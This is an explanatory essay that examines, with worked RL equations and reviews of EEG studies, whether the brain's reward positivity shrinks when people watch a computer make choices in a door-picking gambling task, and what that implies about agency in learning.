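# Choice, Agency and Feedback Signals in Reinforcement Learning

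## The question and the ideas it rests on

In a common laboratory gambling game, a player picks one of two identical doors on a computer screen. A green arrow then signals a small win, or a red arrow a small loss. In a variant, the computer picks the door and the player only watches, but the arrows are the same and the player still wins or loses the same amounts. Yet electrodes on the scalp record a larger difference between the brain's responses to wins and losses when the player picks the door.

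Psychologists and neuroscientists often explain this response through reinforcement learning (RL), a mathematical theory of how a learner comes to act better by trying things and tracking the rewards that follow. Hassall, Hajcak and Krigolson (2019) used the theory to interpret the effect of choosing in *The importance of agency in human reward processing*. They think the response points to "a volitional RL agent trying to learn the value of its actions".

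This claim infers a lot from a scalp recording. For it to hold, the signal must play a part in learning, and the learning must concern the person's own actions and not simply what happens next. The learner must also be volitional, meaning that its actions originate within it and not in an instruction or some other outside trigger. Alternatively, people may just care less about a gamble that a machine makes for them, and Hassall and colleagues conceded that lower motivation might have played a part in their results. How much of the 2019 interpretation is right depends on a few ideas that experiments tend not to separate, starting with the learning theory itself.

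### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning divides the world into a learner and its surroundings. At any moment the surroundings are in some state, such as two closed doors on a screen or a chessboard after twenty moves. The learner takes an action and receives a reward, a single number that is high for good results and low or negative for bad ones. Its policy, or rule for acting, gives the probability of each action in each state. Nobody tells the learner which action is right, so it has to try actions, including some that look unpromising, and shift its policy towards those that bring higher rewards.

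Many learners do this by keeping estimates. An action value, written Q, is the reward the learner expects from taking a given action in a given state. A state value, written V, is the reward it expects from being in a state, whatever it does there. In a long game both estimates have to take in rewards that arrive much later, since a chess position can be worth a great deal an hour before anybody wins. A trial with two doors ends at its arrow, so there is only one reward to predict and a very simple rule will do:

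Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and the arrow means "replace the old estimate with". The bracketed term, r − Q, is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far a single result moves the estimate. When α = 1, the new estimate equals the latest reward, and when α is close to 0, the estimate barely changes. Researchers can estimate a person's α by finding the value that best reproduces the person's choices. In *Characterising reward outcome signals in sensory cortex*, a brain-imaging study in which people learned which responses to pictures were rewarded, the average α was 0.284, with considerable variation between participants.

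Suppose α is 0.3, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and a player who knows nothing about the left door starts from Q = 0. The player picks the left door three times, winning twice and then losing.

| Trial | Result | Q before | Prediction error | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| 2 | win | 0.3 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51 |
| 3 | loss | 0.51 | 0 − 0.51 = −0.51 | 0.51 − 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.357 |

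The second win moves the estimate less than the first because by then the player partly expects it. The loss produces a sizeable negative error only because two wins came before it. If the player had lost on the first trial, the error would have been 0 − 0, and the estimate would not have changed.

State values follow the same rule with V in place of Q. After these three trials V is also 0.357, because the player has only opened the left door in this state. If the player then tries the right door for the first time and wins, the prediction error is 1 relative to the action value of that door, which is still 0, but only 0.643 relative to the state value. The same green arrow can therefore be a large or a moderate surprise, depending on which expectation the learner is correcting. This matters for the 2019 claim because a researcher who finds a brain response that grows with surprise has good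 reason to call it a prediction error, but still does not know whether the error belongs to an action or to a situation.

Both kinds of estimate are "model-free", meaning that the learner stores how well things turned out but has no model of how the world works. A model-based learner uses such a model to plan. Hassall and colleagues restricted their account to model-free learning, and the door game offers little opportunity for planning anyway.

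### Actions and cues

Psychologists made a similar distinction long before anyone wrote down the equations. In instrumental learning, an animal learns the consequences of its own actions. Edward Thorndike concluded from his early experiments that an animal tends to repeat an action that has brought it reward. In Pavlovian learning, the animal learns what a cue predicts. Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that food was coming, and the food arrived whether or not they salivated.

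It is natural to describe instrumental learning with action values and Pavlovian learning with state values, treating the cue as the state. A person who watches a computer open doors is much like one of Pavlov's dogs. The doors signal that an arrow is coming, and the person can estimate from past arrows how often it will be green, but can't influence its colour. Each arrow can still turn out better or worse than the person predicted.

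Hassall and colleagues wrote that, strictly speaking, Pavlovian learning falls outside reinforcement learning because the learner initiates no actions. Computer scientists generally define the field more broadly and treat estimating state values as a standard part of it. The rule for V needs only a stream of states and rewards, with no decisions. The choice of definition affects how surprising the evidence looks. A learning signal that appears when the person does nothing is an anomaly under the narrow definition but expected under the broad one, in which case the question is why it should shrink.

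Whether the brain uses different systems for the two kinds of learning is a separate question. Röhlinger, Albrecht and colleagues studied it with EEG recordings in *Neural Processing of Immediate versus Delayed Feedback in Action–Feedback and Stimulus–Feedback Associations*. They expected the striatum, a structure deep in the brain with a central role in reward, to be good at linking actions to feedback. They expected the medial temporal lobe, better known for its role in memory, to do most of the linking of stimuli to feedback. If the division is roughly that clean, a signal from the striatal system might favour actions even when volition plays no part.

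### Moving, selecting, controlling and feeling in control

When the computer takes over the doors, the player loses several things at once. They no longer select an option, and they may no longer make a movement. They may also lose control, if their actions affected the outcome to begin with. They will probably lose some of their sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, what follows.

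Casino gambling, an example Hassall and colleagues also used, shows the differences between moving, choosing, having control and feeling in control. A traditional slot machine requires a movement, the pull of an arm, but offers no choice. A roulette player chooses a bet. A person who stands by while somebody else bets their money neither moves nor chooses. Gamblers often feel that they can steer the ball or the reels, although they can't. At least in principle, a player may also have real control over a machine but feel none because they are convinced it is rigged.

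Writers tend to use the word "agency" for more than one of these ideas. In the introduction to the 2019 paper it means control over actions and their outcomes, while in the discussion it means the sense of such control. In most door games, the sense of control differs greatly from actual control. In the paper's own game, players won on half of the trials, in random order, whoever picked the door, so they had as little real control when they chose as when they watched.

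For two options, A and B, where every win pays the same amount, a simple difference measures control:

control = P(win | A) − P(win | B)

The vertical bar reads "given", so that P(win | A) is the probability of winning given that the player takes option A. If door A wins 80 per cent of the time and door B 30 per cent, control is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Over a hundred trials a player who always opens A can expect 80 wins, and one who always opens B can expect 30. If each door wins half the time, control is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the player can expect 50 wins by any method whatever, including a coin toss. (A negative result only means that B is the better door. The distance from zero is what counts.)

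The formula is closely related to the learning rule. With wins worth 1 and losses worth 0, an action value moves towards the probability of winning with that action and then fluctuates around it. In the game with real control, the player's Q for door A will end up near 0.8 and the Q for door B near 0.3, and the gap between them approximates the control. With no control, both action values settle around 0.5, and so does the state value. A player who learns a separate value for each door then knows no more than a player who learns one value for the whole game. Prediction errors still occur, because each win is about 0.5 better than expected and each loss about 0.5 worse.

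The formula counts wins but ignores their size, so it would mislead at a roulette table. On a European wheel, a bet on red wins 18 times in 37 and a bet on a single number wins once in 37, but the payouts differ so that the average loss is the same. A and B must also be actions the learner can take. If the computer picks between a door that wins 80 per cent of the time and one that wins 30 per cent of the time, the onlooker has no control over the outcome, even though the doors differ greatly.

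Players' beliefs are a further complication. Hassall and colleagues told their players that one door led to a win and the other to a loss. Had this been true, the choice of door would have determined the result on every trial, and a player who could see behind the doors would have won every time. A player who couldn't would have had an even chance at either door, so the formula would still have given zero over many trials. Players who believed the instruction therefore believed that their pick mattered, but had no way to pick well. Paul, Angus and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing*, likewise told their participants that choosing the correct door could increase their pay, although the program had already set the outcomes. In a "choice" condition of this kind, participants select a door and believe they have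 control, but they have none.

It is harder to say whether picking a door is volitional. According to Haggard (2019), the key features of volition include leading to movement, having no external trigger, responding to reasons, and aiming at a goal or outcome. Picking a door has only some of these features. The player moves and wants to win, but the appearance of the doors prompts the response, and two identical doors give the player no reason to prefer one. The player still selects one door over the other, but this is a fairly minimal sort of volition. Philosophers disagree about whether selecting and learning from the result would be enough to make something an agent.

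### The reward positivity

The brain response is measured with electroencephalography (EEG), which records small voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp. These voltages arise when large groups of neurons are active together. EEG tracks them millisecond by millisecond but shows only roughly where in the brain they originate. A single trial is too noisy to show the response to an arrow, so researchers align many trials to the moment the arrow appears and average them. Activity unrelated to the arrow tends to cancel out, leaving a curve called the event-related potential.

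Researchers measure the reward positivity by averaging win trials and loss trials separately, then subtracting one curve from the other. Hassall and colleagues subtracted the loss curve from the win curve and took the mean difference between 252 and 288 milliseconds after the arrow, at an electrode over the front and middle of the head. If a player's win curve averaged 9 microvolts in that window and the loss curve averaged 4, the reward positivity would be 5 microvolts. Other laboratories use somewhat different windows, often 200 to 300 milliseconds.

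Stewardson and Sambrook's *Reward, salience and agency in event related potentials for appetitive and aversive contexts* distinguishes an event's motivational salience (how important and unexpected it is) from its value relative to what one expected. A win and a loss can be equally salient but differ in value. If wins and losses are equally frequent, much of the response to salience should appear in both curves, and subtracting one curve from the other is meant to remove it. The standard door game also makes wins twice as large as losses (for instance, 50 cents against 25), on the grounds that people feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size.

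Older papers call largely the same response the feedback-related negativity, the term Walsh and Anderson (2012) used in their review, *Learning from experience*. Proudfit (2015), in *The reward positivity*, explains how the name came about. (Greg Hajcak Proudfit is also the Hajcak of the 2019 paper.) In the early 1990s researchers found that the brain produces a sharp negative voltage when people make mistakes. In 1997 Miltner, Braun and Coles asked participants to press a button one second after a sound, then told them whether their timing had been right. Being told their timing was wrong produced a negative deflection much like the one after mistakes. It was natural to regard this as the brain's reaction to an error. When researchers found a similar dip after losses in gambling studies, they kept the negative name, in several versions.

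Proudfit argues instead that the difference between wins and losses comes from a response to wins, an idea he credits to Clay Holroyd and colleagues. His best evidence comes from a version of the door game in which a cue told players before each trial whether they could win or break even, or lose or break even. Breaking even produced the supposed loss response in both cases, even when it was the best result on offer, and only wins produced a different response. Statistical decomposition of the curves similarly showed that wins and losses both produce one positive wave at around 200 milliseconds and another at around 300, and that a win adds a third that fills the gap between them. After a loss, the gap remains and looks like a negative wave.

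The sign of the published number matters less. In the example above, win minus loss gives 5 microvolts and loss minus win gives −5. Paul and colleagues point out that the two names are interchangeable for such differences. They subtract reward from no reward, so a stronger response is more negative. *Emotional Context Modulates Neural Prediction‐Error Encoding* subtracts in the opposite order. The name does not reliably indicate the order, since *Relationship between reward-related evoked potentials and real-world motivation in older people living with human immunodeficiency virus* uses the term "reward positivity" but plots loss minus gain. Some figures, including one of Proudfit's, also plot negative voltages upwards.

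Paul and colleagues tested whether the reward positivity behaves like a prediction error by repeating, in thirteen laboratories, a 2005 study that had found no effect of expectation. Before each trial, players saw whether one, two or three of four doors hid a prize, so the chance of winning was 25, 50 or 75 per cent. If the prize is worth 1, an unexpected win should give an error of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and an unexpected failure to win an error of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, a difference of 1.5. The difference should be 1 for even odds and 0.5 for expected outcomes. The replication found the largest difference in the response for unexpected outcomes, as the theory predicts and contrary to the original study. This is fair evidence that the reward positivity carries something like a prediction error. Because the players had no real control, it also shows that expectation can affect the response where there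 are no better actions to learn.

Researchers agree less on whether the response covers bad surprises as well as good ones. Cavanagh and Holroyd, whose review is covered in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Distinguishes Instant Treats from Long-Term Triumphs*, argue that it responds only to outcomes that are better than expected and is added to a background common to all feedback. The preprint of the review, *The Reward Positivity: A Goal Prediction Error*, assigns bad surprises to the N2, a negative wave that belongs to this background. Paul and colleagues think that the measured difference probably captures both. This disagreement matters for comparisons between chosen and imposed outcomes. A smaller difference on forced trials may mean that wins evoke a smaller response or that losses do, and readers cannot tell which if a paper reports only the subtracted value.

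## What theories of reward learning predict when choice is removed

The 2019 claim builds on a theory that Holroyd and Coles set out in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (2002). They combined research on the negative voltage that appears on the scalp when people make mistakes with previously separate research on a group of neurons in the midbrain. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger, into the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum.

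Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons while monkeys learned to press a lever when a light came on. Early in training, the neurons fired a burst when the reward arrived. Once a monkey knew the task, they fired the burst when the light came on instead, and did not respond to the reward. If the reward failed to arrive, their firing dropped when it was due.

A prediction error would behave like this in a learner that corrects its expectations continually and not only at the end of a trial. Computer scientists call the method temporal-difference learning. Its error is:

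δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the value of the current state and V(next) that of the state that follows it. (Versions for longer tasks also discount later rewards.) Suppose a trained monkey expects one unit of juice when the light is on and nothing before that. When the light comes on, δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives and the trial ends, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If no juice comes, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These values correspond to the burst, the lack of a response and the drop.

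In Holroyd and Coles's model, a "critic" in the basal ganglia computes this error, and dopamine carries it to the rest of the system. The error corrects the critic's predictions and trains several "motor controllers", brain areas that each produce their own response. It also trains the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, to select which controller moves the body. When dopamine dips, it inhibits neurons in the anterior cingulate less, and their activity produces a negative voltage at the scalp.

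The scalp signal needs one more ingredient. Each controller has an eligibility trace, a short-lived record that it was recently in charge. The trace is zero when a trial starts, peaks when the anterior cingulate selects the controller, and falls to a fraction of its peak after the response. The model multiplies the two quantities:

scalp signal = prediction error × eligibility trace

Until the person responds, the trace is zero, so even very bad news produces no signal. Holroyd and Coles concluded that the signal, unlike the dopamine dip, specifically indicates that a response had worse consequences than expected. They linked this to a principle of instrumental learning that an animal should learn only when reward or punishment depends on its behaviour.

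The equation requires less than the principle does, because any response leaves a trace, whether or not it affects the outcome. Holroyd and Coles's own experiment illustrates this. Fifteen people pressed one of two buttons when a picture appeared, then won or lost a cent. The button determined the result for some pictures but not for others, where the result was random. The signals after bad and good feedback differed by an average of 4.1 microvolts for the random pictures but only 1.5 where the button mattered. As people learned which button was right, the signal moved from the feedback to the press, where it averaged 6.4 microvolts. The feedback signal was therefore strongest where participants had no control, although nobody had told them so and they were still looking for the right button.

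For the door game, the equation predicts a normal signal when the player picks a door, even though the outcomes are random. It also predicts a normal signal when the player presses a key to make the computer pick, because some controller had to produce the key press. Taken literally, the theory is mostly about acting rather than choosing, so it predicts no signal only when the player does nothing.

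Holroyd and Coles found some evidence that the expectations behind the signal come from earlier outcomes. After the random pictures, the difference between bad and good feedback was 4.3 microvolts when the result differed from the previous one for the same picture and button, and 3.0 microvolts when it was the same. In their simulation, this happened because the critic attached a value to the response. But the comparison included only repeated presses of the same button, so a learner that kept one value for each picture and ignored the buttons would show the same pattern.

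### One trial, two learners

In reinforcement learning, a prediction error can arise without a response, let alone a choice. In the earlier example, the player opened the left door three times, won twice and then lost, which left a state value of 0.357. On the fourth trial, the right door opened for the first time and paid 1.

An actor-critic learner, the general type to which Holroyd and Coles's model belongs, keeps a state value and a separate preference for each action. The preferences determine how often it takes each one. For two doors, a common rule is:

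P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(L − R))

L and R are the preferences for the left and right doors. If both started at 0 and are updated with the same learning rate as the state value, 0.3, then L is now 0.357 and R is 0, so the player picks the right door with probability 0.41. As before, the win produces an error of 0.643 relative to the state value. The critic uses this error to raise V to 0.357 + 0.3 × 0.643 = 0.55. The actor uses the same error to raise R by 0.193, which raises the probability of picking the right door next time to 0.46.

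If the computer opens the right door, the error is still 0.643 and V still rises to 0.55. The player's actor did nothing, however, so no preference earns any credit and the probability stays at 0.41. Removing the choice removes one use of the error and leaves the error itself intact. (Programmers can let the actor learn from the computer's picks too, but they usually correct for how often the learner would have made the same pick. If the computer picks at random, the correction here would multiply the actor's change by 0.41/0.5 = 0.82.)

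A Q-learner keeps action values instead. Its value for the right door is 0, so the error is 1 and the new value is 0.3. The update rule has no term for who opened the door.

| Learner | Who opens the right door | Prediction error | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | player | 0.643 | V rises to 0.55; P(right) rises from 0.41 to 0.46 |
| Actor-critic | computer | 0.643 | V rises to 0.55 |
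| Q-learning | player | 1 | Q for the right door rises to 0.3 |
| Q-learning | computer | 1 | Q for the right door rises to 0.3 |

Q-learning is "off-policy", which means it can learn the value of one way of acting while something else, such as a computer, chooses the actions. Suppose a door currently valued at 0.5 leads to a room with two boxes worth 0.8 and 0.2, and the computer opens the worse box. A learner that uses the action actually taken values the room at 0.2, so its error for the door is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and it lowers the door's value. A Q-learner values the room at 0.8, because it could open the better box itself next time, so its error is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and it raises the door's value.

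A Q-learner can learn as much about an action from a forced trial as from a free one. It may even learn more, because a learner that always avoids an action when given a choice never finds out what reward it brings.

Dopamine neurons also seem to respond to rewards when there is no choice. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) reports that their rapid responses depend on how unpredictable a reward is, in both Pavlovian and instrumental settings. If the scalp signal does depend on choosing, either something changes the size of the dopamine response, or the dependence arises between the midbrain and the scalp.

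### Why imposed outcomes might evoke a smaller response

Because the reward positivity is a difference between two averages, some explanations can't work in their simplest form. Suppose the brain response is proportional to the prediction error, with g microvolts for each unit of error. Let w be what a win is worth to the player and l what a loss is worth. If the player's expectation V is the same before wins and losses, then:

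reward positivity = g(w − V) − g(l − V) = g(w − l)

Subtracting the response to losses from the response to wins cancels the player's expectation. A player who expected to do better with their own picks than with the computer's would therefore show the same win-loss difference in both conditions. A smaller reward positivity on forced trials has to come from a smaller g, which scales the prediction error, or from a smaller gap between w and l, the values of a win and a loss.

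Expectations don't cancel if the response reflects only good surprises, because only g(w − V) remains. But people who feel in control probably expect to win more often, so their wins would surprise them less. Choosing would then make the response smaller, which is the opposite of what needs explaining. Expectations also don't cancel when players can learn which option is better, since wins then tend to follow high expectations and losses low ones. The difference between responses to wins and losses should shrink as players learn, as it did in Holroyd and Coles's experiment.

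In Holroyd and Coles's (2002) theory, the eligibility trace serves as g. The simplest alternative keeps g constant and treats the reward positivity as a general prediction error, which occurs whenever an outcome differs from expectation. Donkers, Nieuwenhuis and van Boxtel (2005) moved towards this view in *Mediofrontal negativities in the absence of responding*, after finding a similar brain response in people who only watched a slot machine. They argued that if it was the same response, Holroyd and Coles's theory might have to include learning unrelated to recent actions. A general prediction error can explain why the signal still occurs without choice, but it can't explain on its own why the signal should be smaller.

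Lower motivation could explain the reduction by narrowing the gap between w and l. If a player cares less about the computer's gamble, the difference between winning and losing matters less to them, even though the money is the same. With g at 5 microvolts, a gap of 1 on chosen trials and 0.4 on imposed ones would give reward positivities of 5 and 2 microvolts. Consistent with this, Schultz describes experiments in which monkeys received 0.15 millilitres more juice than the average of a gamble, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly in the range of amounts where extra juice mattered more to the animal. The reward positivity could therefore be a prediction error and still shrink because people are less interested. The motivational explanation competes with the claim about agency much more than with the claim about prediction errors.

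The effect of attention is harder to predict because it depends on how attention combines with the rest of the response. If the win curve is 9 microvolts and the loss curve is 4, inattention that halves both reduces the difference from 5 to 2.5, but inattention that takes 2 microvolts off each leaves the difference at 5. A loss of attention should also affect other parts of the EEG. To check that their passive participants were following the game, Donkers and colleagues used the stimulus-preceding negativity, a slow wave that builds up while people wait for something important. To gauge how likely the participants thought each result was, they also measured the P3, or P300, a later positive wave that is largest towards the back of the head and is sensitive to an event's importance and subjective probability. If both waves shrink along with the reward positivity on forced trials, an explanation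 specific to learning from actions looks less likely.

*Just Do It* (Ashby, Zetzer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the sense of agency sets the size of g. It cites estimates that only about half of the dopamine neurons in one part of the midbrain fire spontaneously, because inhibition silences the rest, and only the active ones can respond to an error. In this theory, a stronger sense of agency lifts some of the inhibition, so more neurons respond and the same error causes a larger rise or fall in dopamine. If a game suddenly became random, the player's dopamine signal would stay strong for a while, because it takes many trials to notice the loss of control.

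Ashby and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned to sort lines into four categories, received 300 trials of random feedback, and then returned to the original task. Random feedback produces large prediction errors, which should have made people unlearn the categories. But they relearned the categories faster than they had first learned them, so the errors apparently had less effect during the random phase. Because people chose their answers throughout, the result is more informative about useless feedback than about the absence of choice. Ashby and colleagues also cite the 2019 door experiment in support of their theory, so it can't serve as an independent test.

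Another difficulty is that they write about feedback that depends on behaviour but define contingency as the correlation between expected and actual outcomes. Someone who watches a light that always precedes a reward can predict every outcome, so they would score very high on this measure despite having no control over the outcomes.

Agency might also amplify positive prediction errors more than negative ones. *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues*, an animal study, explores this possibility in simulations, and it also appears in models of human choice. The simulations reproduced the study's basic effects. They also predicted that animals with agency would end up responding more overall, which the data did not confirm, possibly because the measure had reached its ceiling. Uneven amplification would affect the reward positivity much as even amplification would,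 by increasing the difference between wins and losses. If V is 0.5 and agency multiplies only positive errors by 1.5, that difference grows from 1 to 1.25. Researchers could tell the two apart by looking at the win and loss curves separately.

### Surprise without value

On a surprise account, the brain response depends on how unexpected an outcome is, not on whether it is good or bad. One standard measure of the surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, in bits. In the standard door game, the odds are even, so a win and a loss each carry 1 bit. The difference is zero, so surprise alone can't produce a reward positivity in that game, with or without choice. If the chance of winning is 25 per cent, a win carries 2 bits and a loss about 0.4. At 75 per cent, the figures swap, so the difference should change sign.

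The brain's response to unexpected events can contaminate measurements of its response to reward. In *The feedback correct-related positivity*, Holroyd, Pakzad-Vaezi and Krigolson asked twelve people to count appearances of a fruit picture that was unrelated to reward and appeared on one trial in eight. The same people also guessed when a second had passed, and other fruit pictures told them whether they were right. Rare target pictures and rare bad feedback both produced the N200, or N2, which grows with unexpectedness. Rare good feedback added a positive wave at about the same time. Holroyd and colleagues concluded that what researchers had taken for a special response to errors was the ordinary N200, and that most of the variation came from the positive wave on correct trials. The 2002 theory had instead attributed the signal to the dip after bad outcomes.

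The measure a researcher uses matters when the player has no choice. Measuring only the negative wave after losses may pick up surprise. Donkers and colleagues faced this problem because their passive viewers produced the wave when an expected gain or loss did not occur. They thought the N200 and the feedback response probably both contributed to it.

### The predictions side by side

The table below gives the win–loss difference that each account predicts relative to an ordinary free-choice trial, assuming that wins and losses are equally common. Feedback on a forced trial is useful if it can improve a later choice, and useless if the outcomes are random. For example, it is useful when the computer opens one of two doors with different odds and the player will later choose between them.

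| Condition | Response trace | General prediction error | Learning from own choices only | Agency as amplifier | Motivation or attention | Surprise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | full | full | full | full | full | none |
| Forced choice, useful feedback | full if the player presses a key | full | little or none | reduced | nearly full | none |
| Forced choice, useless feedback | full if the player presses a key | full | little or none | reduced | reduced | none |
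| No response | none | full | none | further reduced | reduced | none |
| No cue | none | full | none | further reduced | reduced | none |

The column for learning only from one's own choices shows the strictest form of the 2019 interpretation. The general prediction error covers both actor-critic learning and Q-learning. It predicts a full difference even without a cue, because a person who sees nothing before the arrow can still learn how often arrows are green. When feedback is useful, these entries apply early on, before learning reduces the difference.

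The entries for motivation are the least certain. People may find a game dull because they have no choice, because the feedback is useless or because they have been sitting still for twenty minutes, so the account fits almost any result unless researchers measure interest separately. Motivation, the agency amplifier and learning from own choices all predict a smaller response for forced choice with useless feedback. The door game tests this comparison, so a smaller response there does little to distinguish between them.

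### From a smaller signal to a volitional learner

The route from the recording to the 2019 conclusion has five premises:

1. The reward positivity carries a reward prediction error.
2. It is smaller when something else makes the choice, even though the outcomes are the same.
3. The absence of choice causes the reduction, and lower interest, weaker attention or the lack of a movement does not.
4. A prediction error that depends on choice serves to update the values of the person's own actions.
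5. A system that learns from its own choices in this way is volitional.

Free-choice trials with different odds can test whether the signal is a prediction error. If it reflected only surprise, the difference between wins and losses would reverse when wins became common. The replication by Paul and colleagues gives reasonable support for a prediction error. The second premise is the most directly observable of the five. Testing it requires comparing free choice with forced choice where feedback is useless, while matching the amounts and odds exactly.

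Ruling out other causes requires more conditions. If the signal shrinks because players don't move, it should be as large for forced choices with a key press as for free choices, and drop only when the player makes no response. Lack of interest is harder to rule out. People have a reason to care about a door they didn't pick when the feedback is useful, so a signal that recovered on those trials would count against a special role for choice. That recovery would fit an explanation based on motivation, but it would also fit a learner that tracks action values and gives more weight to results it can use. If the signal stayed small even though people clearly paid attention to the feedback and learned from it, choice would look more important.

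The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which has little support from learning theory. A Q-learner updates action values even on forced trials, and an actor-critic learner updates a state value even on free ones, so a signal's dependence on choice is neither necessary for learning about actions nor enough to establish it. To see which value the error corrects, a researcher would need free choices between doors with different odds. Suppose a player has learned that door A wins 80 per cent of the time and door B 30 per cent, and opens each equally often. If the player compares a win with the action values, the error is 0.2 after A and 0.7 after B. If the player compares it with a single state value of 0.55, the error is 0.45 after both. The standard door game can't provide this test, because its action values and state value settle at the same number.

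No row in the table tests the fifth premise. A program could pick doors with a random number generator and apply the Q-learning rule only after its own picks, and its prediction errors would exactly match the column for learning from own choices. Calling the program volitional would require a reason unrelated to the size of its errors.

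## EEG experiments that take away choice, action or cues

By 2019, researchers had spent more than a decade removing choices and movements from gambling tasks to see whether the reward positivity still appeared. They mostly agreed that it is larger when people choose, but disagreed about how much of it remains when they don't. If the signal served only to teach people about their own actions, none of it should remain.

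### The experiments before 2019

*ERP correlates of feedback and reward processing in the presence and absence of response choice* (Yeung, Holroyd and Cohen, 2005) tested whether the brain's response to bad feedback reflects learning about the actions that led to it or only an evaluation of the outcome. If it reflects learning about actions, it should disappear when people take none. The first experiment compared a gambling task, in which outcomes appeared to depend on participants' choices, with a task that offered no active choice. The second compared the gambling task with one that required no movement. The response was smaller in both comparison tasks but did not disappear in either. The reduction was also related to how involved participants felt, so motivation might explain it.

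Donkers and colleagues used a slot-machine task to address the same question. Fourteen people watched three digits appear one after another, without pressing any buttons. Three identical digits won 10 euro cents in gain blocks and cost 10 cents in loss blocks. No other result won or lost money.

When the first two digits matched, the third matched them half the time. Before the third digit, a watcher in a gain block should therefore expect 0.5 × 10 = 5 cents, so a mismatch gives a prediction error of 0 − 5 = −5 cents. In a loss block the watcher should expect −5 cents, so a mismatch gives an error of 0 − (−5) = 5 cents. A brain response that follows the prediction error should go in opposite directions in the two kinds of block. Instead, a mismatching third digit produced a similar negative wave about 250 milliseconds later in both. On its own, this result looks like a reaction to a broken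 run of matching digits.

Donkers and colleagues had some reason to think that more was involved. The same people did a timing task, and those with a large wave in the slot-machine task tended to have a large one after being told that their timing was wrong (the correlations were about 0.7). Some people produce larger scalp voltages than others, which may account for part of the correlation. But the slot-machine wave correlated much more weakly, at 0.21 and 0.34, with the wave that followed people's own mistakes in a third task.

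The follow-up, *Mediofrontal Negativities to Averted Gains and Losses in the Slot-Machine Task* (Donkers and van Boxtel, 2005), is more informative. It varied the odds and took the difference between the brain responses to missed gains and escaped losses, which removes whatever the two have in common, including most of the reaction to a broken run. This difference grew steadily as the mismatch became less expected, as a prediction error would. *When Things Are Better or Worse than Expected*, by Potts, Martin and colleagues, also found a signed response. Activity over the front and middle of the scalp was positive after an unpredicted reward and negative when a predicted reward failed to arrive, although participants did not have to act and were not told to pay attention.

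*Medial Frontal Event Related Potentials and Neural Reward Prediction* (Martin and Potts, 2011) compared active and passive blocks of one task. Each trial began with a cue that predicted reward. Either the participant or the computer then selected a picture to the left or right of the cue, and the participant got the outcome attached to it. The negative response was largest when the outcome was worse than predicted, and this effect was stronger when the participant had made the choice.

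Hassall and colleagues write that removing people's agency in Martin and Potts's study "obliterated" the reward positivity. In their abstract, Martin and Potts write only that the participant's own choice "enhanced" the effect, which suggests that some effect was present without choice. Part of the disagreement over what remains without choice may therefore come from how researchers describe one another's results.

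In *Perceived control increases the reward positivity and stimulus preceding negativity* (2017), Mühlberger, Angus and colleagues changed how much control people believed they had. For the 25 women in the experiment, a picture of an attractive man signalled a correct choice and a picture of rocks signalled an incorrect one. The researchers told them that in one block they could work out a rule for clicking the mouse that would show them only men, and that in the other block the pictures would appear at random. The pictures were actually random in both blocks. Both blocks produced a reward positivity, but it was larger when the women thought there was a rule to find, so a difference in belief was enough to change the response.

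These experiments manipulated different kinds of agency. In *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation*, Kaiser, Buciuman and colleagues (2021) distinguish motor agency (triggering an outcome with a movement), choice agency (choosing which action to take) and outcome agency (being able to bring about the outcome one wants). They note that experimenters can provide each kind for real or only create the illusion of it. Yeung and colleagues removed choice and then movement as well. Mühlberger and colleagues varied only the illusion of outcome agency.

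Kaiser and colleagues cite fourteen EEG studies in which more agency of some kind went with a larger reward positivity or an equivalent measure, so the direction of the effect has fairly broad support. However, their list gives no average effect size, and it can't show which kind of agency is responsible because many of the experiments changed more than one kind at once.

### Four versions of the door game

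According to Hassall and colleagues, nobody had compared the effects of choice and action in the same people. They tested 26 students at the University of Victoria and excluded two because their recordings were faulty. Each student played four games of 60 trials, in an order that varied between students. A win paid $0.14 and a loss cost $0.07. The researchers showed the students a box of cash beforehand to convince them that the money was real.

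Each game removed part of the standard version. In the no-choice game, players pressed the spacebar and the mouse cursor then moved to a random door. In the no-response game, the cursor moved by itself while players kept their hands off the keyboard. In the no-cue game, players saw no doors, only a small cross for half a second and then the arrow.

| Game | What the player did | t(23) | p | Effect size d |
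|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | clicked on a door | 6.16 | below 0.001 | 1.26 |
| No choice | pressed the spacebar | 2.12 | 0.046 | 0.43 |
| No response | watched the cursor move to a door | 2.11 | 0.046 | 0.43 |
| No cue | watched arrows appear | 1.98 | 0.059 | 0.40 |

Each row reports a test of whether the average reward positivity was reliably above zero. The effect size d is that average divided by its standard deviation across participants, so it reflects how consistent the difference was from person to person as well as how large it was. A d of 1.26 against 0.43 therefore doesn't mean that the voltage was three times as large. A separate test showed that the reward positivity differed between the four games, F(3,69) = 10.67, p < 0.001. Which game people were playing accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in the reward positivity, after excluding stable differences between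 people.

Hassall and colleagues expected the signal to shrink again when they took away the key press, as it had for Yeung and colleagues, but pressing the spacebar made no visible difference. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Holroyd and Coles's model, in which any response leaves a trace that allows the signal to occur. The delay before feedback probably doesn't explain the result. The arrow came 0.8 to 1 second after the spacebar press but only half a second after a click on a door, so the trace could have faded. But feedback also came about a second after the press in the timing task that Donkers and colleagues used, and the response to it was clear. It is more likely that the movement matters little when it decides nothing.

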